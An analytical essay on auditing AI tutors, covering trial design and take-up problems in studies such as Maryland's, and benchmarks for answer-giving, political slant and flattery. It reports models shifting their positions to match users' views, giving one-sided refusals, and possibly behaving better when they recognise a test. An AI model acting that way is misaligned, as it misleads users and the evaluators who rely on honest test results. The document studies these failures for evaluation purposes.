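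For the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low report an intention-to-treat gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD and calculate that a full year of active participation would produce a gain of up to 0.14 SD. The latter figure covers the whole programme, including Khan Academy's exercises. Dividing the intention-to-treat gain by the share of students who chatted with Khanmigo would attribute gains from the exercises to the chatbot.

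Low take-up also makes harm very hard to detect. If every student uses a tutor that lowers its users' scores by 0.1 SD, a trial needs about 800 students in each group for the loss to be two standard errors from zero. If only 15% use it, the average loss is 0.015 SD, and the trial needs about 35,600 students in each group, or 44 times as many.

### The University of Maryland trial

A trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 best illustrates these problems. The university had built its own AI tutor, the Virtual Study Assistant, and its provost asked for a study before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from mathematics and biology to English.

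The tutor ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using materials that each instructor had chosen. By default it gave direct answers, but instructors could set it to guide students towards the answer instead. Two or more instructors of a course had to agree to take part before the researchers randomly assigned them, according to the University of Maryland's *AI Pilot Research Study*, a recruitment notice. In some cases, the researchers matched instructors of similar courses instead. Half of the 30 instructors added the tutor to their course pages, and the other half taught as usual.

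In courses that both groups taught, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 SD lower. Their recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments was 0.90 SD lower. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, a conference version of the paper, adds that they visited the course site on fewer days (−0.51 SD) and viewed fewer pages (−0.37 SD). Across all the courses, including those matched only with similar ones, grades were 0.29 SD lower, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimated loss was more than twice as large among students whose parents hadn't been to college.

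But only about 15% of the students who were offered the tutor ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Most of the use came from one or two science and mathematics courses, around exam time. Only two instructors had the guiding mode switched on at the end of the term. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in 73.8% of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in 0.7%. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering a chatbot that gave answers on a course page, where most students ignored it.

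### What could have lowered the grades

If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, the loss per user would be

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

That would put the average user behind about 99% of comparable students, which isn't plausible for a tool that many of them opened once. The same division for online participation gives 6 SD, which is even less plausible. The 15% figure covers every course, and take-up may have been higher in the courses that both groups taught. Even if it was twice as high there, the loss per user would be 1.2 SD. Using the figures for all courses avoids this mismatch and gives 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 SD.

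Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that so large an effect from so little use is implausible, because a treatment that most students ignored should have had almost no effect. Bartanen, an education professor, praises the trial's ambition but calls many of the main claims in the trial's paper "at best, unsupported and, at worst, just plain wrong".

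Use by 15% of students can't account for much of the loss. Even if the tutor caused each user to lose 0.5 SD, more than any of the trials described earlier found, users would contribute only 0.075 SD to the average loss. The students who never opened the tutor would still have to lose about 0.35 SD each to account for the rest. The University of Maryland's statement, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, likewise reports that the findings held for students who had access but didn't use the tool.

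The researchers look for the answer in the wider use of AI at the university and in society. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to AI in schools, summarises their suggestion that the tutor made AI seem expected or permitted. Students might then have done more of their coursework with ChatGPT without ever opening the university's tool.

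This could well have happened, but it is unlikely to have produced a loss of 0.37 SD. Practising with a plain chatbot lowered the Turkish students' exam scores by 0.19 SD. Even if every Maryland student had started using AI because of the offer, a loss of that size would explain only half of the fall in grades. A whole semester of copying may do more damage than four sessions, but many students were surely using chatbots already.

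Instructors may also have changed their behavior. An instructor with a chatbot on the course page might set fewer online discussions or encourage fewer questions. Recorded participation would then fall for the whole class, including students who never used the tutor. Users reported asking their instructors fewer questions about the course than non-users in the same classes did, but this comparison can't show whether the instructors changed what they did.

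The remaining possibility is chance. There were thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and instructors set the grades. Suppose that instructors of the same course differ in how generously they grade, with an SD of 0.4. With 15 in each group, the standard error from this alone is

standard error = 0.4 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.15 SD

A gap of 0.3 SD would then be only two standard errors from zero, and enrolling more students in each class would not reduce the standard error. Chance affects participation even more, because one instructor may set a quiz every week and another none all term. The group assigned the tutor may, by chance, have had more strict graders and fewer instructors who set quizzes.

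Chance differences between instructors probably explain a good part of the result, since no other explanation easily accounts for a loss this large among students who ignored the tutor. A smaller real loss is still possible. The provost and staff from the division that built the tutor helped write the paper, and they had no obvious motive to make the tutor look bad.

Some instructors may also have dropped out. *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (Clark, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), a conference session on the trial, describes a study of more than 40 instructors and 3,000 students. If some instructors left after learning which group they were in, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

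Better records could have settled much of this. Each instructor's grades from earlier semesters would have shown who was strict before the trial began. A count of the quizzes and discussions each instructor set would have separated students who skipped activities from students who had none to do. There could also have been a shared exam, marked by people other than the instructors who didn't know which class each student was in.

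Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university is still holding off on a wider release. That decision is reasonable even if the estimated loss is mostly due to chance, because the trial gave no sign that the tutor helped.

### Changing how students use a tutor

Maryland offered its tutor and let students decide how to use it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) tested whether advice makes a difference, using a chatbot built for an econometrics course at a Chilean university. University rules didn't allow Gallegos to withhold the chatbot from anyone, so the trial randomised emails instead of access. Before the midterm exam, a third of about 300 students received messages encouraging them to use the chatbot. Before the final exam, about half received messages on how to learn with it, including prompts that asked for practice questions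 and feedback.

Encouraging students to use the chatbot raised the share who said they had used it by 11 percentage points but didn't improve midterm results. Advice on how to use it raised final exam scores by 0.21 SD. Gallegos concludes that gains come more from guidance on using a chatbot than from adopting one.

The midterm result doesn't support the first half of that conclusion. If using the chatbot had raised each new user's score by 0.2 SD, an 11-percentage-point rise in use would have raised the average by only 0.022 SD. Detecting that would take about 16,500 students in each group.

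The favourable result has the same weakness as Maryland's unfavourable one. The advice raised the share of students who used the chatbot as a tutor by about 10 percentage points. If the whole gain came from these additional students, each of them gained 2.1 SD, which is hardly more believable than a loss of 2.5 SD. Perhaps other students improved their habits without reaching the survey's cut-off for tutor-style use, or pasted the suggested prompts into ordinary ChatGPT. The chatbot did not log individual use, so nobody can check. Auditors should do this calculation for gains as well as losses, because people are much less likely to question a result they like.

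### When the tutor changes during the study

An AI tutor can change during the school year. The company that makes the model can update it, the developer can rewrite the tutor's instructions, and a teacher can change its settings. Partway through the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed how Khanmigo opened. In Maryland, instructors could switch modes at any time, so the number of students in the guiding mode at the end of term may differ from the number in October.

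Changes like these can cancel out in the final result. Suppose a tutor gives good hints for 12 weeks and raises its users' scores by 0.1 SD, then an update makes it hand over answers, which lowers their scores by 0.1 SD over the next 12 weeks. An auditor who tested students only at the end would find no effect and pass a tutor that was now doing harm. Testing them at week 12 as well would reveal both the gain and the loss.

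An auditor could ask the developer to freeze the tutor for the length of the study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but by the end of the study the result may describe a version that no other student uses. A continuing audit should usually let the tutor change and record every change, since students are exposed to whatever version the developer releases. The date of an update isn't enough to identify which version a student used, because developers often give different students different versions on the same day. Each message in the log needs to be labeled with the model, the developer's instructions and the teacher's settings.

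### When the control group uses AI too

In trials of older software, students without a licence usually went without it, but a student without an AI tutor can open a free chatbot. Palmer notes that the Maryland students had access to other AI tools. Survey estimates of how common such use is vary, partly because the surveys ask about different kinds of use. *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) cites research in which 37% of more than 95,000 students at American public universities said they used generative AI at least monthly. Among British undergraduates, 94% had used it to help with assessed work.

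If the control group's chatbots have the same effect as the tutor, a trial measures only the difference in use:

measured effect = effect of using AI × (share using AI in the tutor group − share using AI in the control group)

Suppose using AI lowers a student's scores by 0.2 SD, and 80% of the tutor group and 60% of the control group use it. The trial will find a loss of 0.04 SD, a fifth of the harm to each user. As AI spreads, the difference in use between the groups will shrink, and trials will find less harm from any tutor even if the harm to each user stays the same.

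A harmful tutor can even appear beneficial. Suppose ChatGPT lowers its users' reasoning scores by 0.2 SD and a school's tutor lowers its users' scores by 0.1 SD. In the control group, 60% of students use ChatGPT, so the average loss is 0.12 SD. In the group offered the tutor, the 60% who would have used ChatGPT use the tutor instead, so the average loss is 0.06 SD. The trial would therefore show a gain of 0.06 SD. This is the right estimate for a school deciding whether to offer the tutor, since its students would be better off. But it is wrong as a measure of whether the tutor weakens reasoning, because the students who used it would have learned more without AI.

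Answering that requires a comparison group that doesn't use AI at all. Christian Rojas and colleagues tried this in two sections of an economics course, according to UMass Amherst. They encouraged 29 students to use AI, with guidance, and barred the other 28. Exam scores showed no measurable difference, but a comparison this small could easily miss an effect of half a standard deviation. A ban is also hard to enforce at home, and schools could hardly maintain one for a year.

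The practical alternative is to measure AI use in both groups. Gallegos stapled a short paper survey to each exam and included questions about students' use of other AI tools before the final. About three quarters of the enrolled students took part in that half of the study, far more than opened the tutor in Maryland. Students may understate their use if they think it counts as cheating, and those offered an official tutor may feel freer to admit it. An anonymous form that identifies students only by group would reduce both problems.

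### What an audit has to record

Before the study, the auditor should write down what counts as use, how much use the developer recommends and which mode students are meant to have. The auditor then needs to know how much each student used the tutor, including those who never opened it, and which version and settings were behind each message. Teachers can judge the quality of the tutoring and how students responded from a random sample of conversations. With 400 conversations, the estimated share in which a student just asked for the answer would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points.

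If the auditor randomises by class, the records must also cover the teachers. They should include each teacher's past grades, the work each teacher set during the study, and the date and group of anyone who dropped out. Both groups should answer the same questions about other chatbots at least once a term, because habits can change quickly after a new release.

The plan should also state the minimum take-up the audit needs to reach a verdict. Suppose the harm threshold is a loss of 0.1 SD per user and the audit has 5,000 students in each group, assigned individually. The standard error of the difference between groups is 0.02 SD, so at least 40% of the students offered the tutor must use it for a loss at the threshold to be two standard errors from zero. If take-up is lower and the result is close to zero, the auditor should report the tutor as untested rather than safe.

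## Testing what the tutor says

An auditor can test a tutor by sending it messages and examining the replies, even when too few students use it to reveal its effects. This takes days rather than a school year, so the auditor can repeat it for every new version. Such tests can show that a tutor gives away answers or treats two political views unequally, but they can't show that students learn less or change their minds as a result.

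The auditor can write the student's messages in advance, have another language model play the student, or take a real conversation and ask the tutor to continue it from a chosen point. Each method puts every tutor in nearly the same situation. Students' past conversations with the tutor are more realistic but harder to compare, because different students ask for different things.

### Scripted students who push for answers

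*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or fixed set of test items, that tests whether tutors do students' thinking for them. The researchers took about 500 questions each in mathematics, physics and chemistry and had a language model turn them into messages from students who want a shortcut. Each message invites one of 11 kinds of harm, such as making the student dependent on the tutor. Another model removed unsuitable items, leaving 3,135 single messages and 2,820 longer conversations. In one conversation about the price of socks, the student asks how two prices are related, then asks for a step-by-step explanation, then demands the answer, and finally begs the tutor to solve the whole problem.

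A reply counted as harmful if most of the three models judging it labelled it harmful. As a check, two doctoral students with teaching experience labelled 900 replies and 300 conversations. Hazra and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76, but this seems to measure the students' agreement with each other, not with the models.

Ten of the 11 tutors were models from 2024 or earlier, so the results for GPT-5-mini are the most relevant. Its harm rate in physics, averaged across the 11 categories, was 34% for single messages and 74% for conversations. It made very few false or misleading claims in the conversations, but it failed to let students check their own work in more than 90% of the conversations that tested this.

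A tutor that passes a test with single messages may therefore give in to a persistent student. *Microsoft's Study and Learn Whitepaper Review* describes a similar failure, in which a study tool wrote an essay for a student who kept asking for small improvements. But the scripted students in the longer *SAFETUTORS* conversations were also pushier, so length alone may not explain the higher harm rate. Because every script invites a harmful response, the 74% figure does not estimate how often the tutor fails in ordinary homework.

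The definition of harm is also debatable. Suppose a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. Hazra and colleagues would call it unsafe for the tutor to reply that x is 5 and show the working. But students in Cao's study did better with immediate answers and explanations than with hints. The harm rate measures departures from one theory of good tutoring, and some of those departures may help students.

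### Replaying real lessons

Good tutors help more at some moments and less at others. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, presents TutorMoments, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI that tests whether an AI tutor can tell these moments apart.

The researchers started with 462 transcripts of online lessons, almost all in mathematics, between human tutors and American children in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers read 122 of the transcripts and marked moments when the tutor should have given support, for instance by breaking a problem into steps, or demanded more, for instance by asking the child to explain a correct answer. The test uses 260 moments of each kind. When several teachers judged the same moment, they all agreed only about two thirds of the time, so no tutor could satisfy every teacher.

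The AI tutor receives the lesson up to the chosen moment and continues it for three replies. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the child and is given the whole original lesson, which should help it reproduce the real child's misunderstandings. A scoring model then describes what the tutor did, breaks the description into short statements, and uses them to determine whether the tutor gave support, demanded more of the child or helped too much. The tutor succeeds if it makes the right kind of move without helping too much.

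Zhang and colleagues compared labels from their scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, with the teachers' labels on lessons they had not used to develop the scorer. It found 90% of the cases in which teachers had noted support but only 55% of those in which they had noted a demand for more. When it labeled a case as too much help, at least one teacher had done the same 72% of the time, but two or more had only 36% of the time.

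The researchers tested each model with a brief instruction to tutor well and again with detailed instructions on when to help and when to demand more.

| Tutor | Demanded more when the child was ready: brief instruction | Detailed instructions | Avoided helping too much: brief instruction | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 83% | 46% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 65% | 60% | 82% |
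| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 49% | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5% | 53% | 17% | 67% |
| Human tutors | 18% | – | 50% | – |

With the brief instruction, all the models usually missed the chance to demand more. The human tutors did little better, but the comparison is unfair to them because the teachers had been told to look for moments the tutors handled badly.

The exact percentages are unreliable, since the scorer misses many demands for more and may be too quick to report excessive help. The effect of the instructions is more believable, because the same scorer judged both versions. Even so, the detailed instructions described what the test rewards, and when a child was ready for more, the models mostly asked for a justification. Good human tutors have other options, such as setting a harder problem or leaving the child to work alone.

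Testing GPT-5.5 alone reveals little about a tutor built on it, so an auditor should test the finished product with the developer's instructions in place.

### Scoring what students do next

Real conversations also show how students respond to a reply. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, together with an AI tutor's comments on them. GPT-4.1 scored the comments on eight qualities, such as whether they located the mistake and avoided revealing the answer. It then compared each student's next attempt with the comments to judge whether the student had used them, and whether they had used them correctly.

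Students were more likely to act on comments that met the standards for good teaching, but for most of the eight qualities, they were hardly more likely to make the change correctly. Revealing the answer was a clear exception. When students using the newer of two versions of the tutor acted on a suggestion, they applied it correctly 79% of the time if the comment revealed the answer and 53% of the time if it didn't. Niousha and colleagues think the students who were shown the answer were copying it.

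Judging tutors by students' immediate success would therefore favour the tutor that reveals the most, while scoring teaching quality would miss much of what students do with the advice. The study didn't test students unaided, so it can't show which comments led to learning. The scoring was also only moderately reliable. In a check of 20 exchanges, GPT-4.1 agreed with two human markers on the teaching qualities at kappas of 0.65 and 0.44, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.76.

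### The same essay with the opposite conclusion

An auditor could test for slant in feedback by giving the tutor pairs of essays that argue for opposite conclusions but are otherwise alike, with the same description of the student. The closest precedent, *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), had models comment on 600 persuasive essays by middle school students. It kept each essay the same and changed the description of the student.

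The two essays in a pair should match in length, structure, spelling and quality of evidence. Their topics should come from the school's list of contested questions.

Suppose an auditor submits 200 pairs of essays, each with one essay arguing for a left-wing conclusion and one for a right-wing conclusion. The tutor marks the left-wing essay higher by an average of 0.6 marks out of 20, and the standard deviation of the differences is 3 marks.

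standard error = 3 / √200 ≈ 0.21 marks

95% confidence interval = 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.21, or 0.2 to 1.0 marks

This looks like a small, real slant, but the calculation assumes the pairs are independent, and pairs on the same topic tend to have similar gaps. If there are 20 topics with ten pairs each, and gaps within a topic have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 1.7. The interval then runs from −0.1 to 1.3, so the tutor may have no slant at all. Using two pairs on each of 100 topics would narrow the interval to between 0.1 and 1.1. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models by swapping the countries in questions about international conflicts, handles this problem by resampling whole groups of related questions.

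Even a clear gap in the tutor's marks could mean that the left-wing essays were better. A panel of teachers with varied political views should mark the same essays without seeing the tutor's marks. If the panel favours the left-wing essays by 0.4 marks, only 0.2 of the tutor's 0.6-mark gap remains unexplained, and the auditor needs a confidence interval for that difference.

The auditor should also report the gap in standard deviations of the tutor's own marks. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study in which models marked weak essays too generously and strong ones too harshly. If a tutor's marks are bunched together in this way, a slant could be hard to see.

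Marks are only part of the feedback. To compare tone, people who don't know the purpose of the test can count praise, criticism and requests for evidence. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs of essays, the tutor asks for more evidence only from the right-wing essay in 50 and only from the left-wing essay in 20. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 23 if the pairs are independent. To compare arguments, the auditor can list the main points on each side beforehand and count how many the tutor suggests to each writer.

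### The same question from different students

A tutor might treat both essays fairly and still tell each student what they want to hear. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested for this in 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In most conversations, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned view, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored each answer's position from 0 to 10 and recorded refusals separately. Scoring a refusal as 5 would have made it look like a moderate opinion.

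On a scale where 10 means abortion should be legal in all cases, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in only about 3% of those to everyone else. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, never took a position. All six systems moved towards the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so even those that hold back on politics can flatter users. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave firm answers regardless of the user's views.

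Timoneda also found that Grok 3 shifted its position on abortion towards both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 shifted only towards conservative ones. The average position hardly changed between versions, so an auditor who tracked only the average would have missed this difference.

In a version for schools, the student could mention a view while asking for help with an essay plan. The auditor would check whether students on each side receive the same number of arguments against their own view. Some adaptation is reasonable, since a student who has already made one side's case needs help with the other. A flattering tutor would instead give the student more arguments for the side they already support.

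### Opposing topics and other languages

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for and against 50 pairs of matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. One score measures how similarly the model framed the two subjects. GPT-5.5 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41% and Grok 4.3 25%. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write an equivalent attack on Islam, offering criticism of particular practices and movements instead.

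A second score, which Phan and colleagues call Helpfulness Consistency, averages how helpful each reply is. This doesn't really measure consistency, because a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same score as one that half-helps both. An auditor should instead calculate the gap in helpfulness between the two sides.

On a different test, which checks whether a model helps or refuses both sides alike, GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%. A developer could truthfully quote this result even if its model framed the two sides very differently. *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025) reports that Anthropic, which created the test, has acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

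Most of these tests are in English and about American politics. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that the language of a question is one of the largest outside influences on a model's measured political position, especially on economic issues. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but 19% of those asked in English. A school with many bilingual families should repeat the test in their languages. Bilingual markers can check each reply against the same list of arguments, which is safer than comparing tone after translation. Some differences will be legitimate, such as when the tutor interprets a question in another language as being about another country's laws.

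### Why a good score can mislead

Simulated students often know too much. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models played ten- and eleven-year-old Norwegian pupils taking a reading test. The real pupils got 69% of the questions right on average, while the simulated ones got nearly all right. More capable models imitated the children less well. A tutor that explains badly may look effective with a student who already understands. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their simulated children learned unnaturally well, so they scored only the tutor. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that a tutor trained with one simulated student can also learn shortcuts that work only on that simulator.

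*SIT-Eval* (2026) cites research in which scoring models detected surface qualities but missed support for the student's reasoning and the correction of mistakes. Models can also share a bias, so agreement between them can't replace checking with people. The positions given by Timoneda's two scoring models correlated at 0.92 with each other, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.74 with a human coder's.

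In TutorMoments, Claude scored the tutors, and the two Claude models in the test did best at demanding more of students when given detailed instructions. They may deserve their scores, but a model from another company should check them. Different scorers can also apply different standards of fairness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when GPT-5 scored 250 of the company's political prompts, it sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. An auditor can test a scorer by planting replies with known faults, such as a solution given away or a one-sided list of arguments, and counting how many the scorer catches.

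A tutor may also behave better when the model recognises a test, or when its developer has trained it on similar questions. Phan and colleagues needed only about 1,000 training prompts to raise a small model's framing score from 21% to 62%, above every leading model they tested. The model also improved on other tests, so it hadn't just memorised answers, but the result shows how quickly a developer could prepare for a published benchmark. Auditors should keep some questions secret, send them through ordinary student accounts and compare the results with real conversations. If a tutor gives full solutions to 10% of scripted requests but 40% of similar requests from real students, the auditor should trust the 40% figure.

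The most serious limit is that nobody knows how well these scores predict learning. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether children learn more from tutors that do well on TutorMoments. Researchers could test this by running the benchmark on the 13 AI tutors in the GRE study, whose students took an unaided test. With only 13 tutors, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance.

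### When to study students

Some faults need no further study. A developer should correct false statements and one-sided refusals as soon as an auditor reports them. Other findings leave open whether students are being harmed, and these should lead to a study with unaided tests or questions about students' views. No one has established where the limits should lie, but these would be reasonable triggers:

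- **More solutions given away.** A new version gives full solutions before the student has tried in at least 10 percentage points more conversations than the old one, both in scripts and in real use. With 400 conversations for each version, a rise that large is nearly three standard errors from zero.
- **A slant in feedback.** A gap in marks, requests for evidence or arguments remains after comparison with the teachers' panel, and it points the same way on most topics. The study should measure students' views on those topics and how well they can argue each side.
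- **Flattery on contested questions.** The tutor gives students fewer arguments against whatever view they express. The study should then measure the spread of opinion as well as the average.
- **A difference between languages.** The tutor gives away more answers or omits more arguments in one language. The study should include enough students who use that language to produce a separate result.

Auditors should also pick a few tutors at random from those that passed every test, and study the students who use them. If they study only students whose tutors failed a test, they will never find out how many harmful tutors the tests miss.

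## A design for continuing audits of student outcomes

Testing a tutor's replies can show whether it gives away more answers after an update. To find out whether students then learn less, an auditor has to compare students who have the tutor with similar students who don't. The proposed design repeats that comparison every year the tutor is in use. Auditors would randomly choose which classes get the tutor first, give all students the same supervised, unaided tests, and judge the difference in results against a harm threshold published beforehand. If the tutor appeared to do harm, they would run a second study on other students before drawing a conclusion. No one yet runs an audit like this, though several organisations run parts of one.

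### The nearest existing programmes

Estonia has come closest to such an audit. Its AI Leap programme gives upper secondary students a version of ChatGPT that asks them questions before it helps. According to Apolitical, an online network for public servants, the pilot year covered all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students. The programme continuously tests the app against 19 criteria developed by educational psychologists, such as whether it prompts students to catch their own mistakes, and adjusts the app when it falls short. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are also running a randomised trial, with results due in late 2026. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, which is fewer than one in five of the students in the pilot.

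The Estonian research also serves to validate a set of measures described in OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). Models identify "learning moments" in students' conversations, score the quality of teaching in them, and track each student's persistence and planning over time. Students also take established tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory inside ChatGPT. The measures include exam scores only where a partner supplies them.

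OpenAI developed these measures after a trial of ChatGPT's study mode with more than 300 college students. Study mode raised microeconomics exam scores by roughly 15% but made no detectable difference in neuroscience. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is openly cynical about a company inventing a new measure after getting mixed results. That suspicion is fair, although the new measures include tests that other people wrote. A bigger weakness is that the product under study delivers the tests and its developer helps run the research. OpenAI's description also does not specify how large a decline in student outcomes would require a change to the product, and it does not cover students' moral or political views.

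### Comparing students while a tutor is in use

A holdout group gives the clearest measure of a tutor's effect. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) used one in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* to test Medly, a tutor that helps students in England answer science exam questions. Software randomly assigned 929 students to spend half an hour a week either on a Medly activity or revising by any other means, and blocked the second group from the relevant Medly lessons for four weeks. The Medly group then scored 0.33 SD higher on a 35-mark test (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48).

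That gain is uncertain because 31% of students never took the final test, and the control group lost more students than the Medly group. A model also marked the answers, and teachers could then change the marks. But the trial shows that software can run a holdout in ordinary schools without much work for teachers.

Auditors have to decide whether the holdout group gets no tutor or keeps last year's version. A comparison with no tutor shows whether students would be better off with the school's usual homework. A comparison with last year's version shows only whether the updates made things worse, because any harm that both versions do cancels out.

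A staged rollout is easier for schools to accept, since every school eventually gets the tutor and a lottery decides only who starts first. Estonia is expanding AI Leap in stages, but not in a random order. It planned to add vocational schools and new tenth-graders in September 2026, according to e-Estonia, a government-backed site. Vocational students differ from other students in too many ways for a comparison between the stages to show much about the app. Even with a random order, researchers have a comparison group only until the last schools join, so they can miss harm that takes several years to build up.

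Neither method works for the general chatbots that most students use at home, because schools cannot withhold them. Auditors can instead encourage a random group of students to use one. Gallegos did this by email in Chile, and wrote to only a third of the students to limit how far the advice would spread to the rest. But those emails raised use so little that an audit using similar ones would need more than 500,000 students in each group to reliably detect a loss of 0.05 SD per user. Encouraging students to use something that may harm them is also awkward. An auditor could instead reward randomly chosen classes for doing a term's homework without AI, which might change behaviour more than an email does.

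The easiest comparison for developers to make is between versions of a tutor. Khan Academy tests changes to Khanmigo on live users and adopts a change if its software estimates a more than 95% chance of improvement. Khan Academy also checks that the change hasn't worsened other measures, such as how often Khanmigo makes mathematical errors or gives the answer before the student has submitted one. These tests continually check how Khanmigo and its users behave, but they don't measure what students can do a month later without the tutor.

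One experiment can test several features at once. Oreopoulos and colleagues varied both the AI help and the rule about getting three questions right in a row, so the same 6,000 students provided evidence on each. Fasiang reports that Oreopoulos hopes to keep testing features against one another this way, and also notes that the students practised for only 50 minutes.

Auditors can add new versions of a tutor to such an experiment after it has started. In the GRE study, Northcutt and colleagues added AI tutors as they became available over two months and did not tell students which one they had. Auditors who do this should compare each new tutor's students only with other students who joined in the same weeks, because students who sign up in June may differ from those who sign up in August.

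### The ALEKS study

Sometimes auditors cannot assign students to AI tutors at random and have to rely on natural comparisons, which vary greatly in quality. Rogelberg (2026), in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*, describes research on 26,811 Chinese students. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so whatever led some of them to use it may also have affected their exam results.

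Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found a better comparison in the records of ALEKS, a mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. ALEKS added no AI tutor, so the study is about outside chatbots. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer. Graph problems are much harder to give to a chatbot, because students have to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using chatbots to avoid work, they should have become faster on word problems but not on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The difference should also disappear in a proctored test.

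Rismanchian and colleagues used difference in differences, as Cantoni and colleagues did in their study of Chinese textbooks, and subtracted the change on graph problems from the change on word problems. They assumed that the gap between the two kinds of problem grew steadily after ChatGPT's release, and added up the growth over 11 quarters.

| Outcome | Records | Change on word problems relative to graph problems |
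|---|---|---|
| Practice time, college | 1.2 million | −27% |
| Practice time, high school | 0.9 million | −31% |
| Practice time, middle school | 0.8 million | −9% |
| Practice time, grade 5 | 0.3 million | No detectable change |
| Time per question, unproctored placement test | 7.7 million | −12% |
| Time per question, proctored placement test | 4.5 million | None |
| Odds of a correct answer, unproctored | 3,223 | +85% |
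| Odds of a correct answer, proctored | 6,698 | −25% |

The last two rows come from the test colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Students usually take it once without supervision, practise in ALEKS and then take it again. The study used the second attempt. The software chooses most questions to suit the student's level, which would distort a comparison over time, so Rismanchian and colleagues analysed only the one question in 30 that it assigns at random. This reduced the data from 12 million response times to fewer than 10,000 answers.

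A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer lowers the share of correct answers from 80% to 75%, because 80% correct means odds of 4 to 1, and a quarter less is 3 to 1. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* instead reports a fall from about 80% to 60% on proctored word problems. In standard deviations, the loss is very roughly 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.32.

The method assumes that, without chatbots, results on the two kinds of problem would have changed in parallel. This was not quite true of practice time, because college and high school students were already getting slower on word problems, relative to graph problems, before ChatGPT. Adjusting for that trend makes the later decline larger, at 36% in college and 37% in high school, so the trend doesn't explain the decline. It is hard to think of anything other than chatbots that would make students faster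 only on problems they can paste into a chatbot, and only when they are unsupervised.

The evidence that students learned less is much weaker. The usual test gives p = 0.037 for the fall in correct answers. Randomly shuffling the labels "word" and "graph" among the 66 questions produced an effect at least as large 5.6% of the time, or 2.7% when shuffling only among questions of similar difficulty. Assuming the fall happened all at once when ChatGPT appeared, instead of growing steadily, the estimate is 18% and could be due to chance. The study was also so imprecise that only a fall of about 24% or more would have been statistically significant, so the true fall may well be smaller than 25%.

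Rismanchian and colleagues found no sign that the two kinds of problem were already diverging on correct answers before ChatGPT's release. But those records begin in mid-2020, little more than two years before the release, and much of that period fell during the pandemic. They also tested earlier, hypothetical release dates, but the tests for 2018 and 2019 add little here because there are no answers from before those dates to compare.

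They also argue that only AI use predicts the whole pattern, with correct answers rising in unproctored tests and falling in proctored ones. Two separate causes could produce it too. Students may have cheated with chatbots on unproctored tests while their reading got worse, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. The steady response times in proctored tests count somewhat against this, because weaker readers should take longer. Colleges may also have changed which students they supervise once they began to worry about chatbots. The study can't link a student's practice to the same student's placement test, and nobody observed any AI use directly. (Four of the authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, but it hardly flatters the company to report that students now learn less from its exercises.)

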